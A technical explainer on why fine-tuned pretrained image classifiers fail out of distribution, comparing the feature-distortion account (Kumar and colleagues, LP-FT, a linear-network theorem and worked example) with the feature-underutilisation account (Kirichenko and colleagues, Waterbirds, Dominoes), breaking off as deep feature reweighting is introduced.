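# Feature distortion or feature underutilisation: why fine-tuned pretrained networks fail out of distribution

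## Fine-tuning, features and the failure to be explained

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further on a new, usually smaller dataset after a first round of training (pretraining) on a large, general one. It is a standard way to build image and text classifiers because a pretrained network needs far fewer labelled examples than one trained from scratch. However, a fine-tuned network often does well on new examples that resemble the fine-tuning data but badly on examples that differ from it. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that fine-tuning distorts the useful features learned in pretraining. Another is that those features survive but the network relies on misleading ones instead. A third is that training suppresses whatever features it does not need.

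### Feature extractor and head

Most of the early image experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers can pretrain in several ways. The oldest is to train it to label the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories. MoCo-v2, a later method, needs no labels and trains the network to match altered copies of the same image. CLIP, from OpenAI, trains a network to match images with their captions.

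Whatever the method, the resulting network has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an input into a vector of features. In a ResNet-50, this vector is a list of 2,048 numbers. The head, which is the final, linear layer, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to give a score. The score is f(x) = v · g(x), where x is the input, g is the feature extractor and v is the list of weights in the head. A classifier with several classes has one such list per class. A bad prediction can therefore come from bad features or from bad weights on good features, and much of the dispute is over which of these happened.

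An engineer who wants to use a pretrained network on a new task normally replaces the old head with a new one, since the categories have changed. Full fine-tuning uses gradient descent to train the new head, which usually starts from random weights, and the feature extractor at the same time, so the features can adapt to the task. Linear probing trains only the new head, on the same data, and keeps the feature extractor frozen. For the present question, linear probing is useful mainly as a control, because it shows how well the network can perform with its pretrained features unchanged.

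### Testing in and out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different one, though the task is the same. In one benchmark, the network has to recognise bears, among other animals. The bears in its training images are black bears and sloth bears. The ID test uses new photographs of those two species, and the OOD test uses photographs of brown bears and polar bears.

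In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that full fine-tuning, which had been expected to be the better method, outperformed linear probing in distribution (ID) but not out of distribution (OOD). Across their benchmarks, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% ID and 59.3% OOD, compared with 82.9% and 66.2% for linear probing.

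The results varied widely around the average. Linear probing led by 24 percentage points on one OOD test and by fewer than 3 on another, and it did worse than fine-tuning on the two tests designed to match the original data as closely as possible. On the animal benchmark, the fine-tuned network scored 77.8% OOD, well above the 58.2% of a network trained from scratch. The failure to be explained is that it scored below the 82.2% reached by training only a new head on the same pretrained features, kept frozen.

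Comparisons of this kind have a complication, which is that networks with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrated it with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The latter is ahead on the shifted test, but it has lost 14 points to the shift where its rival lost 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues took 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet, plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, and fitted a line. If β is the OOD accuracy that this line predicts from a given ID accuracy, then

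effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

An ordinary model falls on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. Among the 204 models tested, the only intervention that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and even that did not always work.

On the averages above, linear probing has higher OOD accuracy and lower ID accuracy than full fine-tuning, so it has more effective robustness for any upward-sloping trend line. However, as Kumar and colleagues pointed out, a method also gains effective robustness if its ID accuracy falls while its OOD accuracy stays the same.

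### Core features, spurious features and Waterbirds

A classifier can fail when the species of bear changes between training and testing, or when a correlation in the training data no longer holds. A core feature determines the label everywhere, whereas a spurious feature only correlates with it in the training data. For a bird classifier, the bird's shape is a core feature and the background is a spurious one.

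The standard test of this is Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest. In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

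Bird and background define four groups, each a combination of a label and a spurious attribute. The groups are very unequal in size. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples and makes no correction for groups. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in the two rare groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, which would be zero for the background rule.

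Real networks do better than that rule, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones. Its average test accuracy, weighted by the training proportions of the groups, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The network had fitted the rare images without learning a rule that generalised to new images of the same kind.

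Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, then tested such a network with the misleading cue removed. Their fine-tuned ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds. (This figure differs from the earlier 60.0% because it depends on the details of training. They trained for fewer epochs and used random crops and flips.) When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. A network trained from the start on birds against grey did only slightly better, at 95.5%. They concluded that fine-tuning on the skewed data had left the network with good features for the bird, and that the problem was the weight the head gave to the background.

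The result is striking, but 73.8% and 93.7% are not worst-group figures over the same groups, because removing the background reduces the four groups to two, one per type of bird. The network was also pretrained on ImageNet, and the experiment does not separate the bird features it learned in fine-tuning from those it already had.

### The datasets that recur

| Dataset | Task | What changes between training and test |
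| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background matches the bird in 95% of training images and in half of test images |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair in photographs of celebrities | Gender is the spurious attribute: 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men, and accuracy on that group is the concern |
| Living-17 | 17 categories of animal | Each category contains different subtypes in training and in test, as with the bears |
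| DomainNet | 40 common kinds of object, in the version that Kumar and colleagues used | Training on sketches, testing on photographs, clip art and paintings |
| ImageNet | 1,000 categories of photograph | ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure, ImageNet-R has artistic renditions, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, and ImageNet-A has photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |

Living-17 is one of the benchmarks that Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) made in *BREEDS* by grouping ImageNet categories into broader ones and dividing the members of each group at random between training and test. To check that the task remained possible, they showed human annotators training images from two unnamed categories and asked them to sort test images between the two. On Living-17, the change of subtypes made no measurable difference to the annotators' accuracy, so the unfamiliar subtypes are unlikely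 to be simply too ambiguous to classify. The annotators' accuracy cannot be compared directly with the networks', because sorting between two categories is easier than choosing among 17.

The table mixes two kinds of shift. Waterbirds has an in-support shift, because its test set contains only combinations of bird and background that also occur in training, but in different proportions. Living-17 and DomainNet have out-of-support shifts, because their test sets contain inputs that the training distribution could not have produced, such as a polar bear when all the training bears were black bears or sloth bears. Kumar and colleagues drew their conclusion mostly from out-of-support shifts, while Kirichenko and colleagues drew theirs from the in-support shift in Waterbirds. Both observations can therefore be correct, and neither by itself refutes the other's explanation.

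### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Fine-tuning ruined the features" can mean several things, and they call for different repairs.

Feature distortion means that fine-tuning changes the features of some inputs more than others. Suppose a pretrained network has a feature whose value is near 1 for every bear and near 0 for every other animal. Fine-tuning on black bears and sloth bears raises their value to 3, and the head learns a cut-off of 2. Polar bears, which were not in the fine-tuning data, rise only to 1.2, so the head rejects them. The feature still separates bears from other animals, since a cut-off of 0.6 would pick out every bear. If distortion causes the failure, the remedy is to keep the features from changing unevenly, for instance by fitting the head to the pretrained features before full fine-tuning (LP-FT).

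Feature loss is the stronger claim that some information decodable from the pretrained features can no longer be decoded after fine-tuning. In the example, polar bears and white foxes might end up with identical feature vectors, and then no head could tell them apart. Refitting the head would not help, so the engineer would have to protect the features during training or go back to the pretrained weights.

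Feature underutilisation means that the representation contains the features needed for OOD inputs, but the head gives them too little weight, as Kirichenko and colleagues proposed for the bird images. The remedy is to freeze the feature extractor and fit a new head on data in which the spurious correlation does not hold, which takes little compute.

Finally, the network may never have learned the feature, in pretraining or afterwards. Santurkar and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the BREEDS tasks and then refitted the last layer on data from the shifted distribution, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Those networks had no pretrained features to lose, so ordinary training had probably not produced all the features the new subtypes required. Neither careful fine-tuning nor a new head can supply a missing feature, so the remedy has to be different pretraining or more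 varied data.

A single experiment rarely separates all four. If a new head on the fine-tuned features works well OOD, the necessary information is present, which counts against loss and against a feature that was never learned. But a new head can be expected to work under either distortion or underutilisation, as the polar bear example shows. To tell those two apart, one also has to measure how far the features moved for ID inputs and for OOD inputs. If the new head fails, one has to try to decode the same information from the pretrained network, because fine-tuning can only have lost a feature that the pretrained network had.

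## The case that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues attribute poor OOD performance to feature distortion. The new head starts with random weights, so it has to change a great deal before the network fits the task. Full fine-tuning changes the features at the same time, mostly for inputs that resemble the training data, and the head ends up suited to these altered features and not to those of OOD inputs.

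Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified network and then looked for signs of it in real ones.

### A two-layer linear network

The simplified network replaces the deep feature extractor with a single matrix B, so that the prediction is

f(x) = v · Bx.

The input x is a list of d numbers, and B turns it into k features. The labels are numbers rather than categories, and training reduces the squared error. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the true labels are y = v⋆ · B⋆x for both ID and OOD inputs, so one set of features works for both. They also assumed that pretraining has found a matrix B₀ close to B⋆.

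Kumar and colleagues had in mind inputs of about 10,000 numbers, about 100 features, and training inputs that span about 5,000 dimensions. The span of the training inputs, S, is the set of all inputs that can be made by scaling and adding them. With these sizes, many different weights fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point determines which of them training reaches.

The squared error over the training set is L = Σ (yᵢ − v · Bxᵢ)². If rᵢ = yᵢ − v · Bxᵢ is the error on example i, the gradient with respect to B is

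∇L = −2 Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ.

Each step of gradient descent therefore adds some multiple of v xᵢᵀ to B for each training input xᵢ. If an input u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, so its features Bu keep their pretrained values however long fine-tuning lasts. The prediction v · Bu still changes, because v does.

The head and the features also cannot change independently of each other. The gradient with respect to v is −2 Σ rᵢ Bxᵢ, which contains B, just as the gradient with respect to B contains v. If the steps are infinitely small (an idealisation called gradient flow), vvᵀ and BBᵀ both change at the rate 2 Σ rᵢ (Bxᵢvᵀ + v xᵢᵀBᵀ). The difference between them,

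vvᵀ − BBᵀ,

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for any two neighbouring layers with no nonlinear function between them. Theorists call the property balancedness. It means that a head that starts far from its final value cannot get there without the features changing as well.

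### A worked example

The whole process can be followed by hand when the input has two numbers and there is only one feature. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so the correct label is the sum of the two numbers. The pretrained feature is (1, 1)/√2, which points in exactly the right direction and needs only the right head. The head starts at 0, and the training set has a single example, the input (1, 0) with label 1. The OOD test input is (0, 1), also with label 1.

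Linear probing changes only v. Fitting the training example requires v/√2 = 1, so v = √2, and the network's overall weights become √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). These are the true weights, so the network predicts 1 on (0, 1), which is correct.

Fine-tuning changes v and B = (b₁, b₂) together. The training input has a zero in second place, so b₂ has no gradient and stays at 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Because b₂ is constant, balancedness reduces to the statement that v² − b₁² keeps its initial value, which is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. Training ends when the network fits its one example, which requires vb₁ = 1. Substituting v = 1/b₁ gives

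1/b₁² − b₁² = −1/2,

and the positive solution is b₁ ≈ 1.132, with v ≈ 0.884. The prediction on the training input is then 1, as it should be. On (0, 1) it is 0.884 × 0.707 ≈ 0.625.

The error arises because v and b₁ rose together until their product was 1. The head v stopped at 0.884, but b₂ had not changed, so the right answer on (0, 1) still required a head of 1.414. No single head now gives the right answer on both inputs, since a head of 1.414 would give about 1.60 on (1, 0) instead of 1.

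Stopping earlier would not help, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.884 and so the prediction on (0, 1) is below 0.625 at every earlier moment. Training for longer would not help either, because training keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1/2, while the correct solution, v = √2 and b₁ = 1/√2, has v² − b₁² = 3/2.

LP-FT starts from the probed head, v = √2. The error on the training example is already zero, so both gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes neither the head nor the features. A compromise is to fine-tune everything at once but give the head a learning rate ten times higher. The conserved quantity is then v²/10 − b₁², and the prediction on (0, 1) improves to 0.875.

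| Method | Head v | Feature (b₁, b₂) | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuning, head learns 10 times faster | 1.237 | (0.808, 0.707) | 1 | 0.875 |
| LP-FT | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |

### The general theorem

The main result, Theorem 3.3, puts a floor under the OOD error of fine-tuning in the linear model. At every time t during training,

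√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

Here L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD inputs and w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the vector of true weights. The other terms describe the conditions under which fine-tuning fails:

- φ² = |(v₀ · v⋆)² − (v⋆ · v⋆)²| is the head alignment error. It measures how badly the initial head v₀ matches the correct head v⋆. It is usually large for a random or zero head, and if it is zero the floor disappears.
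- cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) is the cosine of the largest principal angle between R₀, the set of directions to which the pretrained features respond, and S⊥, the set of directions perpendicular to all the training data. It is zero if some direction in R₀ lies entirely within the training span. It is large if every direction in R₀ has a large component that the training data never cover.
- ε is the feature error, an upper limit on the distance between B₀ and the ideal B⋆ after the best possible rotation.
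- σ_min(Σ) measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. It has to be positive, which means that the OOD inputs include directions outside the training span.

In the worked example the feature error is 0, φ² is 4 and the cosine is 1/√2. If the OOD inputs vary equally in all directions, with Σ the identity matrix, the floor is about 0.24. The root-mean-square error of the fine-tuned network is 0.375, so the bound is correct but not tight. (The example is one dimension too small to meet the theorem's formal conditions, though its quantities are easy to compute.)

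The proof shows that, at every point in training, the network makes errors either inside or outside the training span. Fine-tuning leaves the features outside the span as they were in B₀, so the network can be accurate there only if the head comes close to v⋆. But balancedness implies that the head cannot move from a distant v₀ to v⋆ without large changes to the features inside the span, and the network then makes errors on inputs like those in training.

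Linear probing has no such lower bound on its OOD error, which shrinks to zero as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. Fine-tuning's error does not, so the ratio of linear probing's error to fine-tuning's tends to zero. In distribution, fine-tuning does better. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, no linear head can fit the training data exactly, but fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does. Fine-tuning's ability to change the features therefore explains both its higher ID accuracy and its lower OOD accuracy.

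The theoretical guarantee for LP-FT is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues proved it harmless only when the pretrained features are perfect. In that case, as in the worked example, linear probing already gives the correct head and no OOD error, so fine-tuning changes nothing and has no error to reduce. Raghunathan, a co-author, described the proof with the same restriction in a later talk, *Rethinking fine-tuning to mitigate feature distortion*. For imperfect features, which are what engineers have in practice, Kumar and colleagues could not put an upper limit on the error of LP-FT, and the evidence for it is experimental.

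### What the argument assumes

The proof depends on the assumptions that the feature extractor is a single matrix, that pretraining is good, and that the OOD inputs lie outside the span of the training data. None of these holds exactly in practice.

In a deep network, an input that is perpendicular to the training inputs no longer keeps its features, because its intermediate features are usually not perpendicular to theirs and updates to the later layers affect it too. Part of the coupling between layers remains. Du and colleagues proved a weaker form of balancedness for ReLU networks, whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. For each unit, the squared size of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. A deep network can therefore distort its features in much the same way, but the theorem does not establish that it will, or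 by how much.

How good pretrained features are depends on the task and the layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), a study of linear probing on vision transformers, attributed the poor performance of the final layers' features to the difference between the pretraining data and the new task. Features from intermediate layers were more robust. A linear probe on the last layer can therefore be a weak baseline when the new task is unlike the pretraining data, which is also when an engineer has most reason to change the features.

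The pretrained network may also lack a feature that the task requires. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a network that has learned all but one of the features behind the labels. In its model, LP-FT does not reach zero test error. Linear probing trains the head without the missing feature, so the head's weights on the other features partly compensate for it. Those weights are wrong once the network has learned the missing feature.

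Their remedy is to train the head much faster than the features throughout, as in the third row of the table above, but taken to the limit where the head is infinitely faster. The head then readjusts continuously, and in the setting they analysed, the pretrained features stay in place while the new feature develops. The result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' claim that training all layers at one rate can damage pretrained features, but it suggests that a good initial head is not always enough to protect them. It applies to test data from the training distribution, so it does not show how either method would perform OOD.

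As for the third assumption, the theorem does not predict failure on inputs inside the training span. The in-support shift in Waterbirds involves only such inputs, so the linear model does not explain why fine-tuned networks misclassify the rare combinations.

### Ten tests on real networks

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on six training sets and ten OOD test sets. Besides Living-17, DomainNet and ImageNet, they trained on Entity-30, CIFAR-10 and FMoW. Entity-30 is another BREEDS benchmark, with 30 broad categories such as fruit and insects. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories. Its OOD tests included STL, a separate collection that shares nine of the categories, and CIFAR-10.1, which its makers collected in almost the same way as the original. FMoW is a set of satellite images to be classified by type of land use, with training images from North America and OOD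 images from Africa and Europe.

Kumar and colleagues used networks from the early 2020s, with a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and ResNet-50s, most of them pretrained with MoCo-v2, for the other datasets. For every dataset except ImageNet, they tried six learning rates for fine-tuning, chose the best by accuracy on held-out ID data and averaged three runs. ImageNet is much larger, so they tried three learning rates and ran each once.

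| OOD test | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 85.1% | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 82.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |
| FMoW | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet (mean of four tests) | 58.1% | 48.1% | about 61% |
| Mean of all ten tests | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

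(The ImageNet figure for LP-FT is the one that the mean of all ten implies.)

LP-FT had the highest average accuracy both ID (85.7%) and OOD (68.9%). Its OOD average was almost ten points above that of ordinary fine-tuning, for a similar amount of computation. Better ID accuracy does not fully explain this gap. When Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at points when both had 97.2% ID accuracy, LP-FT had 90.2% accuracy on STL and fine-tuning had 81.8%.

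The averages depend heavily on a few rows. DomainNet alone accounts for over a third of the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning, and without it the gap falls from 6.9 points to 5.0. Unusually, fine-tuning on DomainNet did worse than probing even in distribution (84.5% against 89.4%), so it did not trade OOD accuracy for ID accuracy there. The small training set, with only about 20,000 images, may be the reason.

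LP-FT's gain over linear probing is also uneven. Most of it comes from the two CIFAR-10 tests and ImageNet. On the four large shifts (Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW), the two methods are within about a point of each other, and LP-FT is slightly behind on Entity-30, though within the margin of error. The results on these four shifts support the claim that LP-FT avoids the damage done by ordinary fine-tuning, but they give little evidence that its second stage improves the features for unfamiliar inputs.

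Further experiments tested the theorem's conditions. If fine-tuning damages good features, it should do relatively better when the features are poor. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a network pretrained by MoCo-v1, an older method, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Fine-tuning now did better than linear probing both OOD (71% to 66%) and ID (96% to 92%). It also did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the OOD images closely resemble the training images. The theory predicts both results, but so does a simpler explanation, that a network gains more from changing its features when they are poor, and that what it learns carries over when the test images are similar to the training images.

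The prediction about early stopping is more distinctive. If the problem were only that fine-tuning ran too long, the network should have matched a linear probe OOD at some earlier point. Kumar and colleagues tested this by choosing the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning by OOD accuracy, which an engineer without OOD labels could not do. They chose the regularisation strength for linear probing the same way. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. The exception was FMoW, where fine-tuning rose from 32.0% to 40.2% and overtook linear probing at 37.1%. The pretrained features may be weak for satellite images, since a linear probe on them reached only 49.1% even in distribution.

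Other ways of limiting the change in the features also improved OOD accuracy on Living-17, though none matched the 82.6% of LP-FT. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.7% in this comparison. Giving the head a learning rate ten times higher raised accuracy to 80.4%, and penalising movement of the weights away from their pretrained values raised it to 80.0%. Freezing the pretrained network and training a second network beside it gave 81.0%, but lowered ID accuracy somewhat.

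The OOD gap between fine-tuning and linear probing varied with the choice of pretraining but did not disappear. On Living-17, fine-tuning a CLIP ResNet-50 scored 67.3% OOD, against 78.6% for linear probing. With a larger CLIP vision transformer, the scores were 81.5% and 87.6%. LP-FT recovered most of the difference in both cases but stayed slightly below linear probing.

Kumar and colleagues expected the gap to widen as pretraining improved, because fine-tuning can do more damage to better features. Later evidence partly supports this. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang and Cheung (2024) found that fine-tuning reduced robustness across the pretrained models they tested. After fine-tuning on small datasets, models pretrained on the largest and most varied collections, such as LAION-2B, lost more robustness than models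 with less pretraining and ended up less robust in absolute terms, a worse outcome than the linear theory requires. However, this happened in the CLIP models tested and not in the supervised ones, so the amount of pretraining data cannot fully explain it.

### How far the features moved

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish distortion from the other explanations, so Kumar and colleagues also measured the features themselves. They calculated the Euclidean distance between each image's feature vectors before and after fine-tuning. According to the theory, this distance should be larger for ID images than for OOD images.

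On Living-17, features moved an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The difference is in the predicted direction and far exceeds the margin of error of 0.0001, but it is small, since the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features. In the worked example, the feature of the OOD input did not move at all. Real OOD images have much in common with the training images, so some movement is expected, but the contrast the theory relies on is weak.

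The difference was also in the predicted direction on Entity-30 (0.0305 ID and 0.0260 OOD) and DomainNet (2.08 and 1.60), but it was reversed on FMoW (0.0487 and 0.0562). In the main comparison, fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing on FMoW, so the failure can occur without the expected pattern of movement.

Distance is an indirect measure of distortion. It adds up the movement of all 2,048 features, including any that the head hardly uses, and movement can be harmless. If fine-tuning doubled every feature of every image, a head with weights half as large would make exactly the same predictions, yet images whose feature vectors were longer to begin with would have moved further. Conversely, ID and OOD features could move equally far in different directions, and one head might then fail to suit both. The measurements are therefore compatible with distortion, but they do not show that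 the head fails on OOD images because their features moved less. Showing that would require fitting a new head to the fine-tuned features.

The comparison with LP-FT is better evidence because it alters the supposed cause. When fine-tuning started from a probed head, the features on Living-17 moved only 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images, nearly 20 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning, and OOD accuracy rose by about 5 points. On the other datasets where Kumar and colleagues measured distances, the features also moved much less and OOD accuracy rose. But starting from a probed head changes more about training than how far the features move, and researchers have since proposed other reasons why LP-FT works.

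### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) seems at first to support the same account. It reports effective robustness after every pass through the training data instead of only at the end. The pretrained networks included ResNets pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. During fine-tuning on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, the pretrained networks' effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. By the end of training, it had vanished on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

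At its peak, the best of these networks correctly classified 10% of the images that every ordinary comparison model in Andreassen and colleagues' study got wrong (4.8% of ImageNet images). Pretraining evidently provided something useful for unusual images, but its effect on overall robustness faded as training continued.

Distortion of the pretrained features cannot explain the decline in the runs with the JFT networks, because Andreassen and colleagues trained only the last layer and kept the feature extractor frozen. They also compared training the whole network with training only its head on CIFAR-10, using six smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet. Effective robustness was about the same either way, and the main difference was that full training reached a higher final accuracy. At least on these tests, a head that fits the training data ever more closely is enough to remove the advantage.

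An attempt to prevent forgetting supported the same conclusion. When a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Andreassen and colleagues kept that accuracy at 63% by mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning data, but the network retained no more effective robustness on CIFAR-10 than it did without them.

Effective robustness can fall even when OOD accuracy rises. In these runs, ID and OOD accuracy both rose during fine-tuning, but OOD accuracy rose by less than the trend for ordinary models would predict, so effective robustness declined. Kumar and colleagues made their claim about OOD accuracy, not effective robustness.

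The two studies also differ in where the effect appears. Effective robustness vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the close copies of the original test sets on which Kumar and colleagues found fine-tuning to be the better method. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, another collection of unusual photographs, some of it remained at the end of training. The distortion theory predicts damage under these larger shifts, but these networks had frozen features, which training could not distort.

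## The case that the features survive and go unused

When Andreassen and colleagues froze the features and trained only the head, robustness declined. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the head is also at fault when the features can change. On their account, a network trained on Waterbirds has good features for the bird, but its head gives too much weight to the background.

If the features survive fine-tuning and go unused, a new head should fix the network's out-of-distribution failures without changing them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published in 2022 on ResNet-50 and on BERT, an early language model from Google.

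### A worked example of underutilisation

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the representation contains only two features. The core feature c equals y plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The spurious feature s equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%. The head computes a score, ac + bs, and the network predicts its sign.

Least squares chooses the weights a and b that minimise the average of (y − ac − bs)². The average of c² is 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise) and the average of s² is 1. The averages of cs and sy are both 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

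2a + 0.9b = 1
0.9a + b = 0.9,

so a ≈ 0.16 and b ≈ 0.76.

An input with the label +1 and a spurious feature of −1 has a score of 0.16 × (1 + noise) − 0.76, which is positive only if the noise exceeds about 3.7. That happens roughly 0.01% of the time, so the network is almost always wrong on such inputs. When the spurious feature agrees with the label, the network is almost always right, and its average accuracy is 95%.

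On balanced data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, the averages of cs and sy are both zero, so the equations become 2a = 1 and b = 0. The new head uses only the core feature, and it is right whenever the noise does not flip that feature's sign, which is 84% of the time in every group.

| Head | Weight on c | Weight on s | Accuracy where s is right | Accuracy where s misleads | Average on the skewed data |
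| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares, skewed data | 0.16 | 0.76 | about 100% | 0.01% | 95% |
| Logistic regression, skewed data | 2.00 | 2.94 | 99% | 32% | 96% |
| Least squares, balanced data | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The near-total failure in the first row is partly due to the squared error. Logistic regression, which is closer to how engineers train classifiers, relies less on the spurious feature, but it still gets only 32% of the misleading cases right, which is worse than guessing.

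More training data from the same skewed distribution would not help either head, because each already has the best weights for that distribution under its loss. The core feature is noisy and is right only 84% of the time by itself, so a head that ignored the spurious feature would do worse on average. Refitting on balanced data therefore lowers average accuracy, here by 11 points. But it works, whereas in the earlier example of distortion no single head was right on both inputs.

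### Birds without their backgrounds

The earlier test with grey backgrounds was part of a larger experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
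| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the correlation between bird type and background in the training images rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on the original images fell by more than 50 points, but accuracy on the birds alone hardly changed. Even a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water could classify the birds with the backgrounds removed.

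The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Yet it scored only 75.2% on the original images, about the same as the network trained on the 95% data. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower a network's accuracy even when it has learned no spurious correlation, so a low score on the original images does not by itself prove that the head relies on one.

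The same pattern appeared when Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on the original images and 92.7% on backgrounds with no bird. The networks therefore use whatever predicts the label, rather than favouring backgrounds in particular.

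The trained network's score for a complete image is also close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, much as the score in the worked example is the sum of ac and bs. Deleting the background helps so much because it removes one term of the sum and leaves the other unchanged.

### Dominoes

Since the Waterbirds networks began with ImageNet features, they may have been able to recognise birds before fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small ResNet-20 networks from random weights on Dominoes images. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to classify and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a handwritten 7 or 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR).

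When the top half predicted every training label, the networks relied on it completely, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. To test whether the features still carried information about the bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues froze them and fitted a logistic regression on data where the two halves were unrelated. When the training correlation was 95% or 99%, this new head did almost as well on all three datasets as a network trained with the top half blacked out.

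At 100% the results were mixed. For comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves alone, which don't contain the objects to be classified, and fitted new heads in the same way. The new heads reached a little over 92% on both MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, but only 61.4% when the objects were cars and trucks. Features learned to tell 0 from 1 are therefore already useful for classifying other simple shapes.

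At 100% correlation, only MNIST-MNIST showed clear learning over this baseline, with a decoded accuracy of about 99% against 92%. On MNIST-Fashion, decoded accuracy was high but no better than the baseline, so the network may not have learned anything about coats and dresses. On MNIST-CIFAR, it was roughly 61%, about the same as the baseline, where guessing would give 50%. A new head could not make the network accurate in this case because training had not produced good features for cars and trucks.

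Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that a network learns the core feature if the spurious correlation has some exceptions, or if the core feature is not much harder to learn than the spurious one. One exception in every hundred images was enough in their experiments.

### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns this test into a method of repair. In its main version it has five steps:

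1. Train the whole network with ERM on the skewed data. This step needs no group labels.
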